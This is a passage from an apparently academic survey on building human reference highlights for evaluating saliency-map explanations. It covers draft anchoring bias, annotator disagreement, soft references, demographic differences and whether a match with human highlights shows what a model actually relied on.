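The most direct evidence on highlights comes from translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark the errors in English-to-German translations and then score each translation. Some translators started from unmarked text, while others corrected the error marks that GEMBA, a tool based on GPT-4, had already made.

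Translators who worked from scratch marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment (about 18 words). GEMBA's drafts contained 1.51, and the corrected versions contained 1.63, which is close to the machine's number and more than three times the unassisted one. A method that marked 1.5 errors per segment would therefore seem to mark far too many when compared with the unassisted reference, but about the right number when compared with the corrected one.

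The extra marks weren't necessarily wrong. GEMBA was built to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false alarm is easier than searching for a missed error, and translators working alone may well have missed some errors. Scores given after correcting a draft also matched a separate set of expert annotations somewhat better than scores given from scratch. Even so, Zouhar and colleagues urge others not to use the procedure to evaluate automatic metrics, because the results favour the metric that made the drafts. They also noticed that both GEMBA and the assisted annotators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, which they treat as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model.

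Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, took a precaution against anchoring. Their model, FactCCX, classifies whether a summary sentence is consistent with the source article, and highlights the supporting passage in the article and any error in the sentence. In one experiment, crowdworkers saw these highlights while judging 100 sentences, and over 90% of their responses rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful. The researchers suspected that seeing the highlights could have biased how people perceived the task, so in another experiment workers marked their own without seeing the model's. Token F1 between the model's highlights and the workers' own was 0.62 for the articles and 0.67 for the summary sentences.

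These scores are free of draft bias, but the study can't show how much bias would have come from correcting the model's highlights, because nobody edited them. Seeing the highlights did affect workers' labels. Workers finished 21% faster, and their agreement on whether a sentence was consistent rose from a kappa of 0.16 to a still poor 0.25 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). That is an increase of about 61%, although the paper gives it as 38%.

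*Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm* compared editing a software draft with drawing afresh as ways to outline tumours and organs on a repeat scan. The outlines that oncologists edited overlapped the draft by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in nearly all cases they overlapped it more than the fresh outlines did. Ordinary variation between drawing sessions may explain part of the difference, but the researchers concluded that there was probably a bias towards approving the draft.

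A draft can affect boundaries and labels differently. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark the start and end of events in surveillance-style videos and label each one. Each person annotated five videos with machine suggestions and five without. Suggestions reduced the spread of end times by 42% and of start times by 27%, while the diversity of labels barely changed. With only 30 videos, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on labels. Still, it suggests that people may defer to a machine on where a highlight should stop even when they decide for themselves what it means.

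### Evidence from labels

Most research on anchoring in annotation concerns labels for whole texts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw no suggestions.

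GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The largest gain was on "health education and support", where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama, a different language model, had a similar increase, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its own suggestions. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts in the unassisted version and 19 in the version assisted by GPT-4, which would change an analyst's account of why people got vaccinated.

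Carelessness is not a convincing explanation. Workers who saw suggestions took no less time than the others and did not fail significantly more comprehension questions about the task. They liked the suggestions and generally found them plausible.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar convergence in how people labelled English social media comments about housing. The same people annotated one dataset unaided and then corrected a language model's labels for another. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the distribution of labels changed significantly. The two rounds used different comments, which could have caused the change, but the model's own labels showed no similar shift between the datasets.

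These results support the general claim that a plausible suggestion moves the reference towards the system that made it, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for highlights. Anchoring could be stronger for highlights, because a person who corrects one implicitly approves dozens of words, whereas a person who labels a text makes one or a few decisions and gives each some attention. On the other hand, a highlight with one wrong word loses only part of its score, while a wrong label is entirely wrong. Vague categories also leave more room for influence than clear ones, and the labels in both studies were largely matters of interpretation.

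### When annotators reject the machine's suggestions

Some studies found annotators quite willing to overrule a machine. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students classified tweets about government pandemic measures as supportive, opposed, neutral or unrelated. One group received suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. These students accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they weren't growing more trusting. They corrected many typical errors, including 99 unrelated tweets that the model had labelled neutral.

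The group with these suggestions also matched the experts' labels on 91% of the control tweets, compared with 71% for the group without any. Agreement within the group was 0.78 with suggestions and 0.48 without. But the suggestions for the control tweets were 97% correct, largely because the model had trained on tweets from the same expert-labelled set, so students who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%. The other tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. A steady acceptance rate rules out growing trust, but students could still have been anchored from the first tweet.

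Zouhar and colleagues have better evidence that people kept reading critically. They damaged some translations with nonsense, such as the words "squirrels are never", and made sure the machine's draft left the damage unmarked. Translators correcting drafts marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working from scratch. Annotators also seemed to notice the machine's failure, since they accepted 84% of its suggestions in the document just before a damaged translation and 73% in the one just after.

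The evidence on medical outlines is mixed too. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists judged 89 of 96 edited outlines and 85 of 96 hand-drawn ones acceptable, a difference that could be due to chance. *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* found that drafts brought the outlines of oncologists from other hospitals closer to the original manual ones, raising the average overlap from 0.76 to 0.82.

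A good draft can therefore improve a reference, and most annotators correct the mistakes they notice, but the draft can still anchor them. In the video study, annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and moved, relabelled, split or merged the rest, but they deleted none. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that people can edit heavily while still working within the structure the machine proposed.

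### Why agreement after correction is weak evidence

Researchers often report high agreement between annotators as a sign that a reference is reliable, because two people who reach the same answer independently were probably responding to the same evidence. This reasoning doesn't apply when annotators correct the same draft, because their answers aren't independent.

Suppose the draft marks 20 of a text's 100 words. Two annotators each unmark two of those words and mark one new word, but they have no corrections in common. They still agree about 94 of the 100 words, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, close to Mihaila's 0.84 for SST-2. If both had approved the draft without reading it, alpha would have been 1.

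Real studies show similar increases. Zouhar and colleagues had two groups of translators mark errors in the same texts, then calculated quality scores from the marks. The correlation between the groups' scores was 0.33 when they worked from scratch and 0.67 when they started from a shared draft, an increase the researchers attribute to the pre-filled marks. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment, all five annotators chose one of GPT-4's suggested labels only 8% of the time when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted them.

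Correcting a machine's draft can make annotators agree more without making them more accurate. In Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, two oncologists outlined the treatment area on scans of 15 patients, and two months later they corrected outlines drawn by software. The overlap between the two oncologists' outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But the corrected outlines of the treatment area were generally no closer to the consensus of a three-person expert panel than the hand-drawn ones.

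A more useful measure of agreement is the share of words changed by either annotator that both changed in the same way. In the 100-word example, that share is zero. This measure still doesn't detect errors that both annotators miss, since two people can overlook the same missing word.

### Reducing and measuring draft bias

The simplest safeguard is to draft with a system that nobody plans to score and that isn't closely related to any system that will be scored. When no available system clearly meets both conditions, projects have several other options.

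Annotators can mark the text and save their answer before they see the draft. The saved answer is then a from-scratch reference, and the draft can still reveal evidence they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to label sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or parenthood. Annotators decided before anyone consulted the model's output, and a senior expert later reviewed some of the disagreements. The study has no comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so it doesn't show how much bias this prevented.

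Having annotators judge before they see the draft gives up most of the time the draft saves. The draft can also still persuade them afterward, particularly if it comes with written reasons. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions from 1 to 5. A GPT-4o argument against the correct answer lowered that answer's average rating by more than a point, though it contained no new facts. Projects that show a draft should probably hide the model's explanation of it.

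Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review only the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. In their data, judges preferred the human answer to one that both parsers had given only 52% to 58% of the time, so the quality loss should be small. For highlights, this would mean showing annotators only the words that several systems had marked. Zouhar and colleagues similarly propose using two different language models to draft error marks.

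Drafting with different systems helps less if they tend to label the same way. In the vaccination data, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's F1 against labels from unassisted people. Using both as drafters would reduce the advantage each has over the other, but it could strengthen their shared advantage over a quite different method.

A project can plant errors in the drafts, adding wrong words to some and removing right ones from others, and count how many the annotators fix. This catches people who approve everything, but it is less informative about borderline cases. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. They caught 82% of the misspelt values and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors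 that could be recognised only by applying the written rules. A word like "acting" is more like the last kind, so a test made up of obvious mistakes will make annotators look more reliable than they are.

In the same experiment, people who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. In the translation study, moving a highlight likewise meant deleting it and drawing a new one. Correction might be more thorough if accepting a word took as much effort as changing it, which would at least remove the incentive to leave the draft as it is.

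**A from-scratch control subset.** The other remedies reduce bias, while a control subset measures it. Researchers choose some texts at random and have people from the same pool, using the same guidelines, mark them without a draft. Other people correct drafts of the same texts. Both sets of references then go through the same scoring. If $F(m, R)$ is the score of method $m$ on reference $R$, the advantage that correction gives the drafting system $d$ over a rival $r$ is

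$$B = \big[F(d, R_{\text{corrected}}) - F(r, R_{\text{corrected}})\big] - \big[F(d, R_{\text{scratch}}) - F(r, R_{\text{scratch}})\big]$$

In the film-review example, $B$ is $0 - (-0.40) = 0.40$. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, it is 4.1 percentage points for Turbo and 3.7 for RBG. Comparing the two gaps cancels out any change that shifts both methods' scores equally, such as a more generous reference.

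The subset needs many texts, and preferably several people per text, so that differences between individual annotators average out. A large $B$ doesn't show which reference is better, since the draft may have helped people find real evidence. Judges who compare the two versions without knowing their origin can help settle this. Until they have done so, a ranking of methods that appears only on the corrected reference is a poor basis for choosing a method.

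## Whose judgement the reference records

Marking evidence from scratch removes the machine's influence, but annotators still have to decide what counts as evidence, and they often disagree about this even when they agree on the label. In Sullivan and colleagues' study of film reviews, agreement was almost perfect on the sentiment but low on the words that supported it.

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found even less agreement on a harder task. At least ten people labelled each of 122 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the same labels as in e-SNLI. Each person explained their choice and highlighted the words that mattered most to the explanation. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights averaged 0.22, and was only 0.25 to 0.31 among people who had chosen the same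 label. For one pair, every annotator chose "entailment", yet the alpha for their highlights was 0.08.

Agreement is higher in the two hate-speech datasets that Muscato, Chen and colleagues study in *Disagreeing Rationales*. In HateXplain, annotators agreed slightly more on highlights (alpha 0.49) than on labels (0.42), perhaps because they highlighted only posts that a majority had judged hateful or offensive, many of which contain the same few slurs. In HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, alpha is 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels. There, two experts only had to decide whether each comment was offensive.

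### Errors, vague instructions and several good reasons

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), a later version of the sentence-pair study, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found only six responses in which the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. The highlights were noisier. On average, people's explanations mentioned just 57% of the words they had highlighted, and many highlights covered whole clauses when the explanation discussed only a few words. This may be partly because the interface let people drag across text.

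Annotators would withdraw a careless answer on reflection, so asking them again is a good test for carelessness. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this with four annotators, who labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained their labels, and later judged whether the explanations were valid. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Agreement on the labels (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this self-check, and to 0.69 after the annotators had also judged each other's explanations. The second increase is less informative because removing answers that colleagues reject is bound to raise agreement. Some pairs still had more than one valid label.

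Vague guidelines cause a different kind of disagreement, in which nobody has made a mistake. In *MDACE* (2023), professional medical coders marked the passages in hospital records that supported each billing code. One team marked only enough evidence to justify each code, and the other marked all the evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the second team marked roughly three times as much evidence per document. That team's counts also include an extra type of code, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. If the guidelines had asked only for "the evidence", a competent coder could have taken either approach.

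Better guidelines won't help when a label has several sufficient reasons. In one of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose "contradiction", one because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Only the second argument depends on the word "dead". Jiang and colleagues found very different explanations for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs.

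The reason a person gives for a label depends partly on habit. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted explanations from the same dataset by type of reasoning and compared four annotators who had worked on many of the same pairs. One relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, another in 16%. A reference made mostly by the first annotator would probably mark different words from one made mostly by the second, even if both annotators chose the same labels.

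The same person can also give the same label for different reasons. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge a sentence against a written caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations from cases where the pattern of disagreement had changed, and in 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. This shows how little can be inferred about a person's reason from their label, though it doesn't show that people are inconsistent, because the photograph gave them new evidence. Annotators can also be fairly confident when they disagree. When the five split three to two on a caption, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

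### Differences between demographic groups

People may also mark different evidence because they have different backgrounds or values. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested this with 744 annotators in six groups, one for each combination of two age bands and three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). The texts came from two sentiment datasets and a set of commonsense questions. One person from each group labelled each text and highlighted the evidence for their own answer.

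The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 of 1,243 texts for which all six groups had chosen the same label, so that disagreement about labels would not affect the comparison. The highlights still differed. Young Black annotators' highlights matched the other groups' least well on the sentiment texts, while White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's.

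The researchers then computed saliency maps for 16 language models with two methods and scored them against each group's highlights. On the sentiment texts, the maps generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on SST-2, where they matched young White annotators better than older ones. On the commonsense questions, scores differed little between groups. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match its highlights well, so comparing accuracy by group would not have revealed the pattern.

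The gaps between groups are modest. With one saliency method, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by an average of 0.054. The consistency across 16 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers scored every model against the same highlights. If one group happened to include several people who marked unusual words, its scores would fall for every model. Still, a single overall score would have hidden these differences, and a reference made mainly by older White annotators would have made the models look somewhat better.

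In *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people from varied backgrounds also rated the plausibility of a model's highlights on a five-point scale. Ratings ranged from 1 to 4 for a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts so that they could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". For a post that openly insulted Muslims, four people gave a 4 and one gave a 3. Five raters are far too few to link such differences to age, gender or nationality. The first post is also harder to highlight because its hostility is implied, so there is no obvious word to mark.

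### What a highlight leaves out

People can also mark the same words and mean different things by them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, the first sentence calls something a "metaphor" and the second calls it a "simile". Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words but chose three different labels. One thought that every metaphor is a simile, another that the two are different but the writer could have produced both, and the third that they contradict each other.

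Radiologists have also disagreed about how to label regions of an image. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists lung scans from 20 patients, with occlusion maps of the regions that had most influenced an AI system's verdict. The radiologists described these regions in their usual vocabulary. Of the 41 distinct regions they described, only five (12%) received the same main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", from everyone who annotated them.

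Unanimity is a strict standard for a group this large. Average agreement was about 70% on scans that the system had classified correctly, and 50% to 66% on the others. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan and knew what the system had decided. The study shows that experts can disagree about what a highlighted region is, and a reference that stores only the region's outline leaves out that disagreement. The study doesn't test whether the radiologists would have marked the same regions themselves, because the system had chosen them.

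Tan offers a way to describe what is missing, by dividing the explanations that people give in language datasets into three kinds:

- **Evidence** is the part of the input that supports the label. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, it might be two sentences from an article about the album.
- A **proximal mechanism** describes how the evidence leads to the label. Here, "it" in the second sentence refers to the album, and the date in that sentence applies to the release.
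- A **procedure** is a rule that someone could follow on new texts. To find married couples, for example, look for "and his wife" between two names.

A highlight contains only evidence. Tan argues that evidence alone doesn't explain a label, because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. A highlight can still be a useful reference for a saliency map, which also gives only locations. But a match shows only that the map and the annotator picked out the same words, not whether the model and the annotator interpreted them similarly.

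### Reasons given after the decision

Annotators usually choose or receive a label and then mark the evidence for it. Tan doubts that people can reliably report how they reached a judgement, and cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that such reports can be highly inaccurate. In research on admissions decisions, people used legitimate information about candidates to justify preferences that depended on race. People can also predict things they can't explain. Most drivers know that turning the key will start the car, but few could describe in detail why.

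A highlight made after the decision is therefore best understood as a justification. It records the words the annotator considers a good reason for the label, which may not be the words that produced the judgement. Suppose an annotator finds a post offensive partly because of its dialect, but highlights an ordinary swear word. A classifier trained on such labels might learn to react to the dialect as well. A saliency map that correctly marked the dialect words would then score badly against the reference, even though those words had influenced the annotator's judgement. The worry is realistic, since earlier research found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

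Jiang et al. and Thorn Jakobsen et al. had people explain labels they chose themselves. This spares annotators from defending someone else's answer, which they had to do in e-SNLI and sometimes in HateXplain, but it doesn't give them better access to their own reasoning.

Annotators' limited knowledge of their own reasoning matters less when the reference is used to measure plausibility. Plausibility is about what people accept as good evidence, and a justification is close to that. The limit is much more damaging to the claim that a model "reasons like a person" because its explanations match human highlights, since the highlights may not show how the person reasoned. The problem is also probably smaller for words that anyone can check. People can agree that "superb" is praise without knowing what went on in the annotator's mind.

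### Settling disputes by decree

Researchers who want more agreement can write stricter guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, where researchers invite annotators to apply their own views, as in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, where they ask everyone to apply one view set out in the guidelines.

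In one experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal views and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines. It was only 0.15 in the third group, which received a short definition of hate speech without the detail, so the definition alone evidently left people to fall back on their own opinions. The experiment tested labels, and highlighting involves many more borderline decisions, so detailed guidelines could raise agreement on highlights by more or less than they did here.

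Suppose six of ten annotators mark "acting" in the film review from the earlier examples, "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving". A rule to mark the thing praised together with the praise would produce the reference {acting, superb, moving}, and a rule to mark only the praise would produce {superb, moving}. If the annotators all follow the same rule, they will agree perfectly, so alpha can't show which rule is better. But a saliency method that highlights exactly "superb" and "moving" would have a token F1 of 0.80 against the first reference and 1.00 against the second. A method that also highlights "acting" would score 1.00 against the first and 0.80 against the second, so whoever writes the rule decides which method scores higher.

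High agreement under strict guidelines therefore shows that annotators understood the rules and applied them consistently, not that they independently recognised the same evidence. The reference includes the guideline writer's theory of the task, for example that naming the subject of praise is part of the reason a review is positive. In descriptive annotation, by contrast, low agreement may accurately reflect how much people differ and be a poor measure of the data's quality.

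Review by colleagues can have the same effect as a rule. *Code Like Humans* (2025) gives alphas of 0.97 and 0.96 for MDACE's two teams, but these measure agreement after the coders had settled their differences through adjudication. In the medical-coding study by Li, Schlegel and colleagues, a second annotator matched the first with a token F1 of only 53.3%. The measures and datasets differ, but the 53.3% figure is more relevant for estimating how closely an independent expert would agree.

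Written rules have an advantage over unstated opinions because other people can read and challenge them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects lose part of this benefit because annotators don't record which guideline they applied to each item. It proposes storing the guideline with the label. For highlights, this could mean tagging the word "acting" with the rule used to include it in the reference. Anyone who rejected the rule could then remove every word that depended on it and rescore the saliency maps.

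### When the rule-maker has authority

When an institution's rules define what a label means, the guideline writer's theory may be the right standard. The CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026) are the current rules for assigning diagnosis codes in the United States, and federal law requires coders to follow them. A coder who uses a code that the rules exclude is wrong, even if they think it describes the patient better. Averaging many coders' opinions would make the reference worse, since some of them would have misapplied the rules.

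Content moderation is similar. Röttger and colleagues note that social media companies need data that follow their own policies. These can be very detailed, and in 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. If a user appeals against the removal of a post, the company has to show which words broke its policy, so the explanation should be graded against a reference built on that policy. Even a perfect match with the reference doesn't show that the policy is fair.

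This defence works better for labels than for highlights. Coders must follow the official rules when they assign codes, but how much text to mark as evidence was a separate choice in MDACE, and its two teams received different instructions. An evaluation can therefore follow the official rules exactly and still depend on a researcher's decision about how long the highlights should be. For film reviews, nobody has comparable authority, so a reader who disagrees with a rule about whether "acting" counts as evidence hasn't made an error, even if the rule is sensible and convenient.

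### Soft references

Researchers can preserve disagreement between annotators with a soft reference, which scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it. Unlike a majority or union reference, it distinguishes a word that just over half of them marked from one that all of them marked.

Muscato and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by training classifiers on majority, union and soft references. They used two training methods. MRP trains a network first to predict hidden parts of the human highlights and then to classify posts, while SRA trains it to classify posts and match the highlights at the same time. They treated the networks' attention weights as saliency maps. IoU-F1 and token F1 compare a highlight with the majority reference, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) compares the full ranking of words with the soft reference. The table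 gives results for HateXplain, with the better of two soft versions for each method.

| Training method and reference | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| MRP, soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

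Among the MRP networks, the one trained on majority references ranked last on IoU-F1 but first on AUPRC. The three SRA networks ranked in a different order on each measure. Across all the versions tested, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the correlation was 0.35, and the SRA network trained on majority references ranked first on all three measures.

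Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer references generally work better, but the evidence is mixed. The highest IoU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a network trained on randomly sampled words, which is hard to explain if the score reflects how well a network has learned people's judgement. The comparison also changes two things at once, because AUPRC uses both a ranking and the soft reference, while the other measures use neither. A cleaner test would score the same maps with one formula against all three kinds of reference.

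Soft references need many annotators. With three annotators, the share who mark a word can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If half of all readers would mark a word, three annotators will be unanimous about it a quarter of the time, and the standard error of the share is about 0.29. Reducing it to 0.10 requires 25 annotators.

A word's share, the fraction of annotators who marked it, also mixes the causes of disagreement. A careless mark counts as much as a considered one, and the share doesn't measure how important people thought the word was. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, give the example "He's not too bad". If everyone marks "not", "too" and "bad", all three words have a share of 1. A map that marks "too" and "bad" then scores as well as one that marks "not" and "bad", although the first map misses the negation.

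Averaging can even give a higher score to a highlight that nobody chose. Suppose two of four annotators mark only "superb" in the film review and the other two mark only "moving", because each thinks one word of praise is enough. Each word then has a share of 0.5. For soft references like this, IoU compares the highlight's value with the reference's value for each word, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The highlight {superb} scores 0.33, although it exactly matches what two annotators chose, while {superb, moving} scores 0.50. Comparing each highlight with the four annotators separately and averaging the results would give both 0.50. The separate scores would also show that the annotators split into two groups.

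### Reporting results by group

If researchers expect annotators' backgrounds to affect their annotations, they can score each map against a separate reference for each group and publish all the results. Readers can then see which groups' annotations the maps match best, and developers can use the scores for the group most like their system's users.

Each added group of annotators raises the cost. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues could afford only one annotator per group for each text, so they couldn't tell whether a disagreement on a single text came from the groups or the individuals. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, and cite a study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

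Researchers also have to decide how to define the groups. Many of the people Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited as Latino described themselves as White in the survey. The researchers replaced participants whose answers didn't match, although they acknowledged that people can identify with more than one ethnicity and that a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. In all, they excluded 185 of 929 annotators, some for failing an attention check or giving a different age. The clearer groups were easier to compare, but they left out people who don't fit the categories.

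Grouping annotators can also hide differences among them. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) models each annotator individually and generates an explanation for each person's label rather than one consensus explanation. This requires data that keep each person's label and reasons together, which few datasets provide.

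## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

Even if every annotator agreed, the reference would record only what people accept as evidence. But researchers often conclude from a high score that the saliency map is right about the model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that tested their explanations quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, the most common criterion. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

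### The missing premise

To conclude that a map shows what the model used because it matches the reference, we must also assume that the model used the evidence in the reference. The usual support for this assumption is the model's accuracy. People labelled the training data for certain reasons, so a model that reproduces their labels has presumably picked up on those reasons.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) rejects the idea that agreement with people shows what the model used, arguing that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. That claim is a little too strong, because human labels do shape what a model learns. But the labels only specify the right answer, and training favors any feature that predicts it.

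Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia cases in its training data come from one hospital, whose technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of each image. The classifier learns to rely on the marker. Radiologists outline the affected part of the lung as the evidence for pneumonia. One saliency method correctly highlights the marker, and its IoU with the outline is 0. Another highlights exactly the outlined area, which has no effect on the output, and its IoU is 1.

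| The model relies on | The map highlights | IoU | Is the map right about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Lung | 1 | Yes |
| Lung | Marker | 0 | No |
| Marker | Lung | 1 | No |
| Marker | Marker | 0 | Yes |

How much a match is worth therefore depends on how likely the model was to use the lung in the first place. Let $p$ be that probability and $q$ the probability that the method's map is accurate, and assume that the two are independent and that the lung and the marker are the only options. Then

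$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a method is accurate 70% of the time. If the probability that the model uses the lung is $p = 0.9$, a match raises confidence in the map to 95%. If $p = 0.5$, confidence stays at 70%, so the match is no evidence that the map is right. If $p = 0.2$, a match lowers confidence to 37%. Real images have many more regions to highlight, so chance matches are rarer, but a method that usually highlights the middle of the chest would still match often.

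### The same problem in a trained network

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, built a simple version of this situation with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a small coloured square to the top-left corner of every image. In one version of the data, the colour matched the digit (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on). In the other, the colours were random. They trained a network on each version and computed plain gradient maps.

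Both networks classified at least 98% of the colour-coded test images correctly. When the colours were randomised, the accuracy of the network trained with the colour code dropped from 99.6% to 46.1%, which confirms that it had relied on the square. For the network trained on random colours, the map's highest point was on the digit in 69.9% of images. For the network trained with the colour code, it was on the digit in 4.8% of images and on the square in 93.7%.

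A researcher who used the digit as the reference would have scored the same saliency method at 69.9% on one network and 4.8% on the other. The lower score is little evidence against the method, since pointing at the square was correct. The 30% of cases that missed the digit on the first network are not obviously failures either. Blank pixels beside a digit can also be evidence, because filling some of them in would turn a 3 into an 8.

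### What a low score could mean

A low score has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different responses:

- The saliency method is wrong about the model, so a different method is needed.
- The model relied on a shortcut, and the map is right to show it. The model needs fixing.
- The reference is wrong or incomplete. The model may have used good evidence that the annotators missed or that the guidelines excluded.

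The overlap score is the same in each case, and looking at the map rarely helps tell them apart. Palikhe and colleagues note that an explanation people find unreasonable may reflect a limitation of the model or of the explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed method. They conclude that someone who judges by visual plausibility is right only when both are sound. They consider trusting a flawed model worse than doubting a good one. The third row of the table shows such misplaced trust in the X-ray example.

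### Can better test cases rescue the argument?

The best defence of overlap scores accepts that they assume the model uses the evidence people marked, and tries to make that assumption true. One way is to score maps only where the model's prediction is correct and confident. This removes cases where the model plainly failed to find the evidence, so that an accurate map could not match the reference. This is a sensible precaution, and comparing saliency methods on wrong predictions needs a good reason.

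However, the filter removes few cases where the model used a shortcut, because a good shortcut produces correct and confident predictions. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, restricting the test to correct predictions would have removed only 0.4% of the colour-coded images for the network that relied on the square. The filter also tends to keep easy inputs, so a method's score on them may not hold for difficult ones.

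A stronger version also requires the model to stay accurate when the suspected shortcut no longer works. The network trained on random colours could not have been using the colour, and an X-ray classifier that performs equally well at hospitals without the marker is very unlikely to depend on it. This raises $p$, but only for the shortcuts someone thought to test. The classifier might still rely on the patient's posture or the type of scanner. Even a model that uses no shortcut may use only part of the outlined area, and an accurate map will then have a low IoU.

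### Shared Interest: using the mismatch to examine the model

The mismatch can be useful for studying the model. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) treats the saliency map as a stand-in for the model's reasoning and looks for patterns in how it differs from the reference. It computes IoU, recall (called "ground truth coverage", or GTC) and precision ("saliency coverage", or SC), then sorts inputs into eight groups based on these scores and whether the prediction was correct.

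| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

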